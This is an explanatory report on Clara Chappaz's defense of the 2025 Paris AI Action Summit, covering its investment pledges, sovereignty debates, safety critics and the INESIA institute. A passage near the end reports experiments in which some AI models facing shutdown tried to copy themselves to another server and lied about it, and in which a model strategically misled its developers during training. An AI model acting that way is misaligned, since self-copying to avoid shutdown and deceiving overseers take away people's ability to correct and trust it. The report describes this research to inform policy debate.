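# Clara Chappaz's defense of the Paris AI Action Summit

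## Who is Clara Chappaz, and what was the Paris AI Action Summit?

Clara Chappaz is a French official and former technology executive who was minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs when France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings on AI, after Bletchley Park in England (November 2023) and Seoul (May 2024). France and India co-chaired it. About sixty governments signed its non-binding closing text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Safety researchers complained that the summit neglected the dangers of the most advanced systems, and Chappaz was among those who defended it.

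*Frontier AI* commonly means general-purpose AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models already in existence. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* uses this definition. A model that qualified in 2023 may therefore no longer qualify two years later. *Frontier safety* is work to prevent severe harm from these models, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or escaping human control. *Public-interest AI* refers to AI tools, data and models that people build for broad social benefit and open to many users, not only for private profit. Examples include a shared dataset for cancer research and a model for a language with too few speakers to attract a company. A government can favor both frontier safety and public-interest AI, but the two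 compete for time on the agenda of a two-day summit.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", in the words of its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The hosts kept the meeting small, capping attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a comparison of the three summits by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

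The main product of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to it along with the European Union. The UK government (2023) presented it as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). A smaller group endorsed joint work on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. That group included France and the French company Mistral AI, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others (UK government, 2023).

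Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly by video. Freshfields lists its themes as safety, innovation and inclusivity, so the agenda had begun to widen before Paris. But people remember the Seoul summit for a set of promises on safety.

These are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Sixteen companies signed them at first, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out what they promised:

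- Each company would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it measures the risks of its frontier models, unless it had already done so.
- The framework would state at what point a severe risk, if nobody reduced it, would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company would do to stay below that threshold.
- If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

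The companies would set the thresholds themselves, with advice from "trusted actors" that could include their home governments, and publish them before the Paris summit. The commitments were voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the international report, welcomed them in the same press release but said regulation would have to accompany them. More organizations joined later, and the British government added their names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

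The governments at Seoul also undertook to develop proposals on severe AI risks, with companies, academics and civil society, for discussion ahead of the meeting in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris summit therefore inherited work on frontier safety, whatever else France put on the program. Ima Bello ran summit work at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. In *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit*, written shortly before the summit, Bello (2025) credited the earlier meetings with the interim version of the international report, the company commitments, and a network of government AI safety institutes that take part in testing models. The full report, by about 100 experts, came out in late January 2025.

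### From "safety" to "action"

The British government was already calling the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" when the Seoul summit closed in May 2024. Two months later, the Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024 portant désignation du conseiller budgétaire et financier* (2024), an order lending a budget adviser to the summit's secretariat, still used the title "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle 2025". (French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security.) By November, the French government's press releases used "Sommet pour l'action". The two names seem to have overlapped for a while, and the order may simply have used an administrative label that nobody had updated.

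The meaning of the change is clearer than its date. CSIS reads it as a move from an exclusive focus on safety toward the adoption of AI, in keeping with the optimism that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records a compatible explanation from Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, who told deputies on 5 February 2025 that the aim was to make the subject more concrete by showing uses of AI in health, industry, climate and education.

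Chappaz addressed the name herself before the same committee on 18 March. She said the summit was not titled "Safety summit" like its predecessors but did put *sécurité* at the heart of the matter, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025). She was slightly wrong about the earlier titles, since only the Bletchley summit had "safety" in its name. The second was officially the AI Seoul Summit.

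### What happened in Paris

More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris AI Action Summit, by CSIS's count, including several dozen heads of state. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the events of the "AI Action Week", which began on 6 February and ended with the two-day summit. Scientists met on 6 and 7 February at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, and a weekend of public events on culture followed. On 10 February the summit opened at the Grand Palais with a forum of governments, companies, researchers, artists and campaign groups. On 11 February the heads of state and government held their plenary session there, while businesses and investors met across the city at Station F, a start-up campus.

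India co-chaired the summit. It also sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on international governance, according to the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. India hosted the next summit in the series in New Delhi in 2026.

The working groups, which the organizers called contact groups, had been meeting since the summer of 2024. They brought together more than 700 people according to the press kit, or more than 800 according to the foreign ministry. Each group had a theme and a French envoy to lead it. The table combines the press kit's account of their work with the aims listed in *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

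| Theme | Envoy | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | Build open infrastructure, such as shared data and tools, for socially useful AI |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Encourage uses that raise productivity and well-being; link up observatories that track AI's effects on work |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Support AI businesses and creative industries together, including on copyright and pay for creators |
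| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Build on scientific consensus about safety and security; develop open technical solutions and common standards |
| Global AI governance | Henri Verdier | Coordinate existing international initiatives and bring in countries that have no part in them |

The organizers justified the public-interest theme by arguing that a few private companies were pulling ahead of everyone else, that countries without such companies were losing control over a critical technology, and that scattered projects and scarce data were holding back work on problems like cancer. They justified the governance theme by pointing out that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none.

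Frontier safety had been the whole reason for the Bletchley meeting, but in Paris it was part of one of five themes, "trust in AI", which also covered cybersecurity, information manipulation, ethics and discrimination. The organizers did promise work on "serious risks" from malicious use, and they planned to review the voluntary commitments that companies had already made.

The summit's best-known results were €109 billion in investment pledges for France, a new foundation for public-interest AI called Current AI, a Coalition for Sustainable AI to reduce the technology's environmental impact, and the Paris statement. CSIS counts 61 signatories to the statement, compared with 29 for the Bletchley declaration and 11 for Seoul's. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories affirm six priorities, the first of which is to widen access to AI to reduce digital divides.

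### Chappaz's career

Chappaz came to government from technology start-ups. She studied at the French business school ESSEC and at Harvard, where she co-founded an online marketplace for second-hand children's products during her MBA. She then held senior posts at three online fashion companies: Zalora in Southeast Asia, Lyst in London and Vestiaire Collective, where she was chief business officer. From 2021 to 2024 she led the French Tech Mission, the state body that helps French start-ups grow and expand abroad, so for three years her job had been to promote the industry whose prospects the summit would advertise. These details of her education and career come from the biography attached to Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz*.

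Chappaz entered Michel Barnier's government on 21 September 2024 as secretary of state for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, the first French minister with AI in her title. A secretary of state is a junior minister who works under a full one, in her case the minister for higher education and research. Within weeks, the centrist deputy Philippe Latombe pointed out that the post ranked last in the government's order of precedence and argued that placing it under higher education drastically limited what she could do.

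That changed on 23 December 2024, seven weeks before the summit, when she became minister delegate, one rank higher, under the new prime minister, François Bayrou, and moved to the economy ministry. The government's March 2025 reply to Latombe, in the Assemblée nationale's *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*, lists her duties as national AI policy, support for the digital industry, the application of European digital laws in France (including the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk), cybersecurity, online harassment and digital inclusion. It does not list the summit, held a month earlier, among them.

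Chappaz left the government on 5 October 2025. A decree of 10 December 2025 made her ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence, a post attached to the foreign ministry. The dates of all these appointments are in HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025 relative à la mobilité professionnelle* (2025), an opinion from the authority that vets the private work of former French ministers. The Fondation France-Asie biography puts her two ministerial posts in the wrong order. The cabinet appointed Adrien Abecassis to succeed her as ambassador on 24 August 2026, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026). By 4 September she had joined Macron's staff as adviser for attractiveness (drawing investment to France), digital affairs and AI, according to FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026). When she spoke about the summit in these posts,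 she did so as a representative of the French state.

### Who did what

The summit was Macron's initiative. Bouverot told deputies that he had decided more than a year in advance to hold it, after the Bletchley meeting. He wrote the opening editorial of the press kit, invited leaders and AI executives to dinner at the Élysée Palace on the first evening, and announced the €109 billion in investment.

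As special envoy, Bouverot ran the preparations and coordinated the contact groups together with the five thematic envoys. She had earlier co-chaired France's national commission on AI. A dedicated secretariat handled the organization, and the foreign ministry coordinated other ministries' contributions. Rachida Dati, the culture minister, organized the cultural weekend, and Laurent Marcangeli, the minister for the civil service, presented the plan for AI in public administration.

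Chappaz's role is less clear, and it looks modest. The press kit does not name her, although the organizers used it to thank the envoys individually. Her clearest documented task dates from 29 November 2024, when she launched the "Convergence IA" challenges with Bouverot and Bruno Bonnell, the official in charge of the state investment plan France 2030. The three invited researchers and companies to propose ambitious AI projects on technical or social problems, according to the French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024). Applicants had until 5 December, and the winners were to present their results at the summit. The call led to 35 challenges. But the press kit credits Bonnell's office with organizing them, so Chappaz's contribution may have been mainly political backing.

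In her March hearing, she also recalled trips abroad before the summit on which researchers, entrepreneurs and members of other governments told her they wanted to join France's approach to AI. She did not say which countries she had visited or what, if anything, she had negotiated there. She mostly said "we", meaning France or its government, and did not claim to have helped draft or negotiate the Paris statement. She generously credited Bouverot and her fellow ministers.

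Chappaz's larger role came after the summit. The foreign affairs committee had questioned Bouverot about the summit's aims five days before it took place. Five weeks after it, the committee called in Chappaz. The deputy in the chair explained that they wanted her analysis of the results and of what should follow from them.

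## What case did she make for the summit's agenda?

Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee on 18 March 2025 that the summit had been an "immense success". Her argument, pieced together from her opening statement, her replies to deputies and several earlier interviews, is that AI will change too many things for a few large companies to control it. In her view, a country that only buys or regulates AI depends on whoever makes it, so France has to build its own models and the computing capacity behind them. She argued that French nuclear power makes this possible with low emissions, and that open, shared tools can bring the benefits to people and countries that would otherwise miss out.

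### Concentration and dependence

On a panel in Davos before the summit, Chappaz said that the value of AI was "very concentrated in the hands of a few players" who had the data, infrastructure, energy and talent, according to The Innovator's *AI Action Summit Preview*. In March she told the committee that AI's development could not be left to a few large companies and had to benefit countries that have no AI companies. For that reason, she said, France had invited countries from all over the world, not only those that develop the best-known models. She had already told Maddyness, a start-up news site, that this view of AI resonated with many countries in the Global South and that the summit was a chance to "bring them on board".

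Her argument about dependence goes back at least to a 2024 speech at ai-Pulse, a Paris technology conference. She described a "third way" for AI, built on ethics, sustainability and broad access, between the market-driven American approach and the state-controlled Chinese one. She also warned that Europe could not leave its future to the voters of a few American swing states. "If we want to be serious about sovereignty, we need to wake up," she said, as quoted in French Tech Journal's *ai-Pulse 2024*.

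At the hearing she said, more soberly, that France could not settle for consuming or regulating AI and had to design it and become a leader in it. The Assemblée nationale's record describes the goal as avoiding "excessive dependence" on solutions developed abroad. That is a much weaker demand than self-sufficiency, and several of her later answers rely on the difference.

She thought France was starting from a good position. More than 1,000 French AI start-ups had raised nearly €2 billion in the previous year. Mistral AI and Hugging Face were known worldwide, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had opened research centers in the country. The state had put €2.5 billion into AI under a strategy that began in 2018 (€2.4 billion according to a French Senate report). It would spend another €360 million on nine university clusters to train 100,000 people for AI jobs by 2030.

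Just before the summit, she told AFP journalists that it had to "position Paris as the global capital of AI", according to Kuwait Times' *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris*. This goal is a little at odds with the talk of including everyone, since a race for leadership usually leaves most countries behind. She seems to have answered that only a power that builds AI can offer others an alternative to American and Chinese AI.

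### The money and the power

Chappaz most often cited the €109 billion in private pledges to build data centers, the warehouses of servers that train and run AI models. The largest part was a €50 billion partnership with the United Arab Emirates. Other projects came from the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack. She said the projects totaled 3 to 4 gigawatts of electrical power (a large nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt). The government had 35 sites ready for data centers, covering 1,200 hectares in total.

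These figures work out to €27 to €36 billion per gigawatt, which is plausible. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French think tank, estimated that 20 gigawatts of AI capacity for Europe would cost €600 to €850 billion, or €30 to €43 billion per gigawatt.

Public computing was a much smaller part of the plan. Chappaz mentioned two supercomputers for researchers, Jean-Zay and the future Alice-Recoque, a €300 million project with French and European funding. She also pointed to the European Commission's plan to mobilize €200 billion, of which €50 billion would be public money.

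Chappaz said investors would choose France for its low-carbon electricity. Nuclear plants supply most of the country's power, which she called the most stable decarbonized energy in Europe. At ai-Pulse, she had also argued on environmental grounds that the source of electricity matters more as AI use grows.

### Current AI and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Two of the summit's results addressed concerns about concentration and energy more directly. Current AI, which has public and private backers, was to fund high-impact projects and the tools developers need to make open models, which anyone can use and adapt. Chappaz told deputies that it had an initial €400 million. The launch announcements gave the same figure in dollars, a difference of only a few percent at the exchange rate of the time. Before the summit, Maddyness reported that the French government hoped to raise €2.5 billion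 over five years, including €500 million in 2025.

The foundation's starting money was less than half a percent of the data-center pledges. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the foundation gives its money away while data-center investors expect a return. Still, the foundation was funding open tools, the part of the agenda that was supposed to spread the benefits.

France launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI in partnership with the United Nations and the European Union. Chappaz described three lines of work: research into smaller models, data centers that use less energy, and uses of AI that combine good performance with the ecological transition. She gave a commercial reason as well as an environmental one, since every unit of energy costs money and lowers the return on an investment. She described the coalition's job as encouraging and guiding, and mentioned no targets or limits.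 Smaller models would not necessarily reduce total energy consumption if the country hosting the coalition was also trying to attract several gigawatts of new data centers.

### Did the pledges match Stargate?

Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR, cited the American data-center project Stargate to argue that France was falling behind. OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025, with a planned budget of $500 billion over four years. D'Intorni said the campus planned with the Emirates would have a 1-gigawatt data center, compared with 5 gigawatts for Stargate's data center.

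Chappaz replied that France's pledges were of the same order of magnitude as Stargate after adjusting for GDP and population. She did not show the calculation. France's economy is about a tenth the size of the American one, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), and a tenth of Stargate's $500 billion is $50 billion. The French pledges were worth about $113 billion when Macron announced them, more than twice that amount. Adjusting for population gives a closer match. France has about 68 million people, a fifth of the United States' roughly 340 million, and a fifth of Stargate is $100 billion.

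Her arithmetic holds, and by one measure she was being modest. But she compared a single project, Stargate, with the €109 billion that was the sum of everything investors had just promised France. The big American technology companies had already spent more than 100 billion on data centers and computing power in 2024 alone, by the think tank's count. Using total American capacity as the benchmark, the think tank concluded that France would need at least 5 to 6 gigawatts by 2028 to keep up in proportion to its GDP, while Chappaz had 3 to 4. A more ambitious target, based on Europe's weight in the world economy, would cost France €200 to €250 billion according to the English edition of the paper and €250 to €300 billion according to the French one, around double the pledges or more.

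Stargate also had a four-year schedule, at least on paper, while Chappaz gave no date by which investors would spend the €109 billion.

Her second reply to D'Intorni did not depend on Stargate. She said that the government had asked people who build AI models how much computing France would need in the next few years, and that their estimates roughly matched the amount pledged. This is probably the better argument, because France can meet its own needs without matching an American project. But she did not name the experts or give their figures.

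### Foreign money, French data and the price of energy

Arnaud Le Gall of the left-wing La France insoumise asked the sharpest questions. He argued that €109 billion in investment with only a small role for the state was not a strategy. He pointed out that the Emirati fund behind the largest pledge was also a partner in Stargate, and that Mistral AI had an alliance with Microsoft. He asked whether the minister could guarantee that the French and American projects would stay separate, and whether data centers holding French people's data would really belong to France.

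Chappaz did not offer the guarantee. She said these were private projects by international companies, and that France should look beyond who was funding them because without computing capacity there would be no models. If France turned the money away, she argued, it would go elsewhere. She defended the Microsoft partnership on practical grounds too, saying that a French company needs distributors to grow and that Europe has none of Microsoft's size.

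To protect sensitive data, Chappaz pointed to SecNumCloud, a certificate that France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, gives to cloud providers that meet strict security rules. She thought some data, for example in defense, needed that level of protection, but not all. When Le Gall said that American law applies to data held in American-owned clouds, Chappaz replied that certified services protect customers against such foreign laws. The French companies OVH and Scaleway were working toward certification with state support. She also wanted a European equivalent. Member states had long failed to agree on one, but she thought the geopolitical situation had made it more likely.

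She had given much the same answer a month earlier, when Philippe Latombe, the deputy who had criticized the rank of her first ministry, asked what data the new centers would store and how France would protect it. He welcomed the investment but wanted public contracts to go to French and European suppliers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*. In particular, he wanted the national health-data platform to move to a sovereign host.

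SecNumCloud answers the question about sensitive data, but it does not settle who decides what a foreign-owned data center computes, for which customers and at what price. Much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of sovereignty. Le Gall believed that France could do nothing without control of the infrastructure, whereas Chappaz thought that having it on French soil was already a large gain.

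Michel Guiniot of the far-right Rassemblement national raised a different objection. He said that energy costs twice as much in Europe as in the United States and that European climate policy would make this worse. He suggested suspending some of the most costly commitments, such as the EU's carbon border tax. Chappaz promised to pass his detailed points to the minister for energy. She agreed that data centers consume a lot of electricity but argued that France's stable, low-carbon supply attracted companies regardless of price, citing the €109 billion as proof. She did not dispute his figure or respond to the idea of suspending climate rules. Later in the hearing she added that AI can also save energy, for example by helping the shipping company CMA CGM choose more efficient routes.

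### What had come of it by late 2026

Thirteen companies announced data-center plans in 2025, either at the summit or at Choose France, the government's yearly investment event. Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026) reports that eleven of them had secured at least one site by June 2026. The Emirati fund MGX and its partners, including Mistral AI and the state investment bank Bpifrance, were building their first campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris. Brookfield had raised its planned investment from €20 billion to €30 billion, for sites at Cambrai and Escaudain in the north.

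The number of available sites also grew, from the 35 Chappaz had mentioned to 63, and 26 of them had a developer by the end of January 2026, according to the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). Companies were looking for 28.6 gigawatts of power in all and had secured 5.8, meaning they had a site and a commitment from the grid operator to connect it. That is more than the 3 to 4 gigawatts Chappaz had cited, although it includes developers who arrived after the summit.

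The government gave two figures for secured power in the June press kit, 6 gigawatts in one chapter and 15 in another. The higher figure is close to the total grid capacity that data-center developers had reserved by the end of 2025, so it may simply be the sum of all reservations.

A data center on a secured site can't run until it is connected to the grid, which takes three or four years even under the accelerated procedure that RTE, the grid operator, created for the largest projects. The first connections are due in 2028 or 2029. The government's progress reports count sites and gigawatts, not euros spent or servers running, so they don't show how much of the €109 billion investors have paid out.

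At Choose France in June 2026, the government announced another €93 billion in pledges across all industries. The largest investor was SoftBank, one of the companies behind Stargate, which plans to spend up to €75 billion on 5 gigawatts of French data centers. The first €45 billion is to provide 3.1 gigawatts by 2031. Nachez, in *Choose France 2026*, counts only that €45 billion as a firm commitment and treats the rest of the €93 billion as conditional or as multi-year plans of varying status. SoftBank's plan comes to about €15 billion per gigawatt, half the figure implied by the 2025 pledges, which suggests that these announcements do not all include the same things. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reported warnings from officials and investors that grid limits and slow approvals could delay delivery.

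The warnings look justified. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu'à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center* that operators in the most crowded parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build, and that projects that may never happen can hold up others in the queue. Reserved capacity rose from 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to nearly 21 in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). Chappaz had told Guiniot that a bill on economic simplification, which deputies were to take up the next day, might help data centers. Parliament passed it thirteen months later, in April 2026. It lets the state treat large data centers as projects of major national interest, with lighter planning procedures and faster connections.

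The investment has brought few jobs so far. *Data centers* (Montor, 2026) reports that the research firm Trendeo counted €67 billion of data-center investment in France in 2025 but only 2,800 jobs. This hurts the government's wider message more than Chappaz's own argument, which did not rest on data-center jobs.

Her energy argument has held up less well than the investment figures. France still produces more electricity than it uses, and nuclear and renewable sources supplied more than 95% of its output in 2025. But *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), a note by The Shift Project, a decarbonization think tank, calls relying on that surplus a very risky bet because it could disappear by 2035 as cars, heating and factories switch to electricity. If most of the projects with grid access go ahead, data centers would consume 80 terawatt-hours that year, twice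 as much as all of France's electrified transport. The think tank considers the risk of shortages before 2035 limited unless renewables grow more slowly than planned, and more serious after that. Chappaz was right that France has clean power to offer today, but she did not tell the deputies what else might need it in ten years.

The evidence since the hearing favors Le Gall on ownership. French companies hold only 9% of the grid capacity reserved by data centers, according to Shift Project figures reported by Breizh-Info. Kloetzli's *Data centers en France* (2026) reports that the Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to operate 65% of Europe's data centers by 2028. Some projects are French. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports that Orange and the asset manager Morrison announced plans in November 2026 for a €3 billion joint venture that would reach 400 megawatts.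 That is less than a tenth of the capacity SoftBank intends to build.

The government has kept Chappaz's vocabulary. Its investment office, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, was still promoting a "third way" for AI at a summit in Nairobi in May 2026, according to its *France 2030* (2026). In early December, Macron called for more public and private investment in AI, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) reports that the candidates to succeed him in 2027 largely agree that France must prepare for the upheaval AI will bring, but disagree about how to achieve technological sovereignty.

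## What did safety advocates object to, and how did she answer?

Safety researchers complained that the summit had set aside frontier safety, the original purpose of the summit series. The deputies who questioned Chappaz in March 2025 were mostly worried about money, ownership and electricity.

### The critics

Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report, wrote on X that AI's major risks were close enough that world leaders should take them much more seriously. "The summit missed this opportunity," he added, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. Before the summit, he had said that he fully supported the organizers' wish to spread AI's benefits around the world. Experts disagree on how likely loss of control is, but he thought the possible harm was so great that governments should take precautions before scientists reached a consensus,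 as they do with some threats to the environment.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, was harsher. He compared the summit to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and the media refuse to acknowledge a comet heading for Earth. The Guardian's *‘Engine of inequality’* (Milmo, 2025) quotes him as saying, "Asteroid denial is back in full swing." He was referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which he thought was one to five years away. He based this estimate on statements from the industry, which has an interest in sounding close to success. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI work, also thought AGI might be five years off, and said that conversations about safety had to continue.

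Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for "greater focus and urgency" on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the economic upheaval it would bring. Only the second of these was a safety complaint, though people often quote him alongside Bengio. His wish for democracies to lead is closer to Chappaz's case for building AI than to Bengio's case for caution.

The most specific criticism concerned the Seoul commitments, under which companies' safety frameworks were due before Paris. The summit was the obvious place to compare the frameworks, but Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained that the program left this out in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that participants had hastily organized presentations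 of the frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the international safety report was discussed in a back room.

Some companies did have frameworks, but governments had no occasion to ask together which companies were late or whether the frameworks' thresholds were any good. Bouverot had said before the summit that there were already quite a lot of commitments and that the task was to make them compatible with each other and with existing rules. That is a reasonable aim, but it does not replace checking whether companies keep their promises.

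The Paris statement also disappointed the critics. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio and Tasin (2025) found no substantial commitments on safety in the statement, although the full international report had just come out. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote that readers had to squint to find anything about safety in its 799 words.

The signatories do say they want AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", as quoted by The Cipher Brief, as well as open, inclusive, transparent and ethical. They also commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. But they add no new promise about frontier models and do not mention loss of control. France may not deserve all the blame, since Torchio reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent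 catastrophe).

### Support for the change of subject

Some scholars were glad to hear less about extinction. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thought the Paris summit offered a chance to permanently sideline concerns about existential risk. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he called these concerns a distraction from the urgent risks of advanced AI.

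The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric and preferred the statement's attention to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and work. The missed opportunity in their title was the failure of democratic countries to agree on how to regulate AI, which was different from the failure Bengio had in mind.

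MacCarthy's disagreement with the safety researchers is narrower than his title suggests. His list of urgent risks includes new kinds of cyberattack and amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, both standard topics in frontier safety. He praised the British and American safety institutes for testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, and he wanted such testing to continue. He disagrees with Bengio about loss of control, which he considers far-fetched. His views on weapons and cyberattacks are hardly a defense of the Paris organizers, who did so little about frontier models.

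A broader defense of the summit is that it focused on present dangers instead of speculative ones. Bouverot opened the meeting by calling AI's environmental path unsustainable, and a trade union leader warned about inequality. But Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of current harms "notably muted" too. Axios described a gathering that largely celebrated AI's potential, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out.

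### Who spoke of "science fiction"?

Bouverot, not Chappaz, made the remarks that annoyed safety researchers most. In an interview before the summit, Bouverot said there was no evidence today that AI could escape human control, and she described the period around Bletchley as "a bit of a science fiction moment". According to the Assemblée nationale, she told deputies on 5 February that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see it as a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks, and not as science fiction.

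Campos and Touzet saw banners in the Grand Palais promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that the opening address dismissed existential risk in the same terms. He does not name the speaker, but Bouverot gave the opening speech.

This attitude was older than the summit. The national AI commission that Bouverot co-chaired had called existential risks hypothetical in its report. Seven months before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, warned that Paris would have to do more than deny the existing framing of AI risk, and advised France to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies. The reaction in February suggests that France did not convince them.

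Bouverot's claim of "no evidence" was also too strong. In December 2024, the safety organization Apollo Research gave several leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some, including o1 and a version of Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked about it. That month, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research also showed that a version of Claude could strategically mislead its developers during training. The researchers set up these situations deliberately, and no model escaped. Bouverot was right if she meant that nobody had yet lost control of a dangerous AI system, but the experiments were evidence that models can behave in ways that would make them harder to control.

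### "At the heart of the matter"

Chappaz does not seem to have replied publicly to Bengio, Tegmark, Amodei or the think-tank analysts. In the Assemblée nationale just after the summit, she talked about national pride, investment and the security of French data. She came closest to answering them at the hearing of 18 March, in reply to a question about something else.

Laetitia Saint-Paul, who was chairing, had asked how the government would deal with terrorists and organized criminals who use AI. Chappaz said that criminals do use it and that the state needed the skills to respond. She also mentioned France's part in international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Her remark that the summit had put *sécurité* at the heart of the matter came in this exchange. She and Saint-Paul were discussing criminal use of AI, and neither raised the possibility of an AI system that nobody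 controls.

Her claim has some basis if *sécurité* means cybersecurity. According to a French government press release, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI presented months of work with French and foreign partners under the summit's "trust" theme. It also organized a cyber crisis exercise connected with the summit, and 19 countries co-signed its analysis of the risks to AI systems (ANSSI, 2025). This work was useful for protecting AI from attackers and for using AI in defense. But "at the heart" is still an exaggeration, because cybersecurity was only one part of one of the summit's five themes.

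Chappaz's claim that security was central to the summit does not hold if *sécurité* means frontier safety. The program had no session on the Seoul commitments, and the statement contained no new commitments. Because *sécurité* can also refer to other kinds of security, she could make the claim sincerely without answering Bengio.

### INESIA

Her second answer was INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which opened on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. It brings together four existing bodies: the computer science institute Inria, the digital regulation unit PEReN, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and ANSSI (LNE, 2025).

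At the hearing, Christelle D'Intorni asked what resources INESIA would have. She feared it would be a small observatory, powerless against the great powers' information warfare. Chappaz gave no figure. She presented it as a strength that INESIA was not a new organization, saying that pooling the work of existing institutes was pragmatic and avoided the cost of another structure. She said INESIA's members could assess the security and transparency of models and check whether they complied with the EU AI Act. INESIA would also work with the international network of AI safety institutes, which share good practice.

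Pooling made some sense, since LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. But measuring how accurately a system recognizes images is very different from finding out whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen. Testing for such dangers requires specialists in weapons and cyberattacks as well as AI, and usually the cooperation of the company that built the model.

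The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) presents the institute as "a first in Europe". That claim is hard to defend unless "Europe" means the European Union, because Britain created its own institute in 2023.

INESIA's cost is difficult to estimate because its members do the work. According to the Sénat, the 2026 budget gave 18 extra posts to the SGDSN, the prime minister's defense and security secretariat, which oversees the institute. Those posts were for the whole secretariat, which has many other duties. Inria gave a clearer sign of investment in October 2026 by launching a €13.5 million research program on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The program is substantial for a field this young, though its budget is about a thirtieth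 of Current AI's initial funding.

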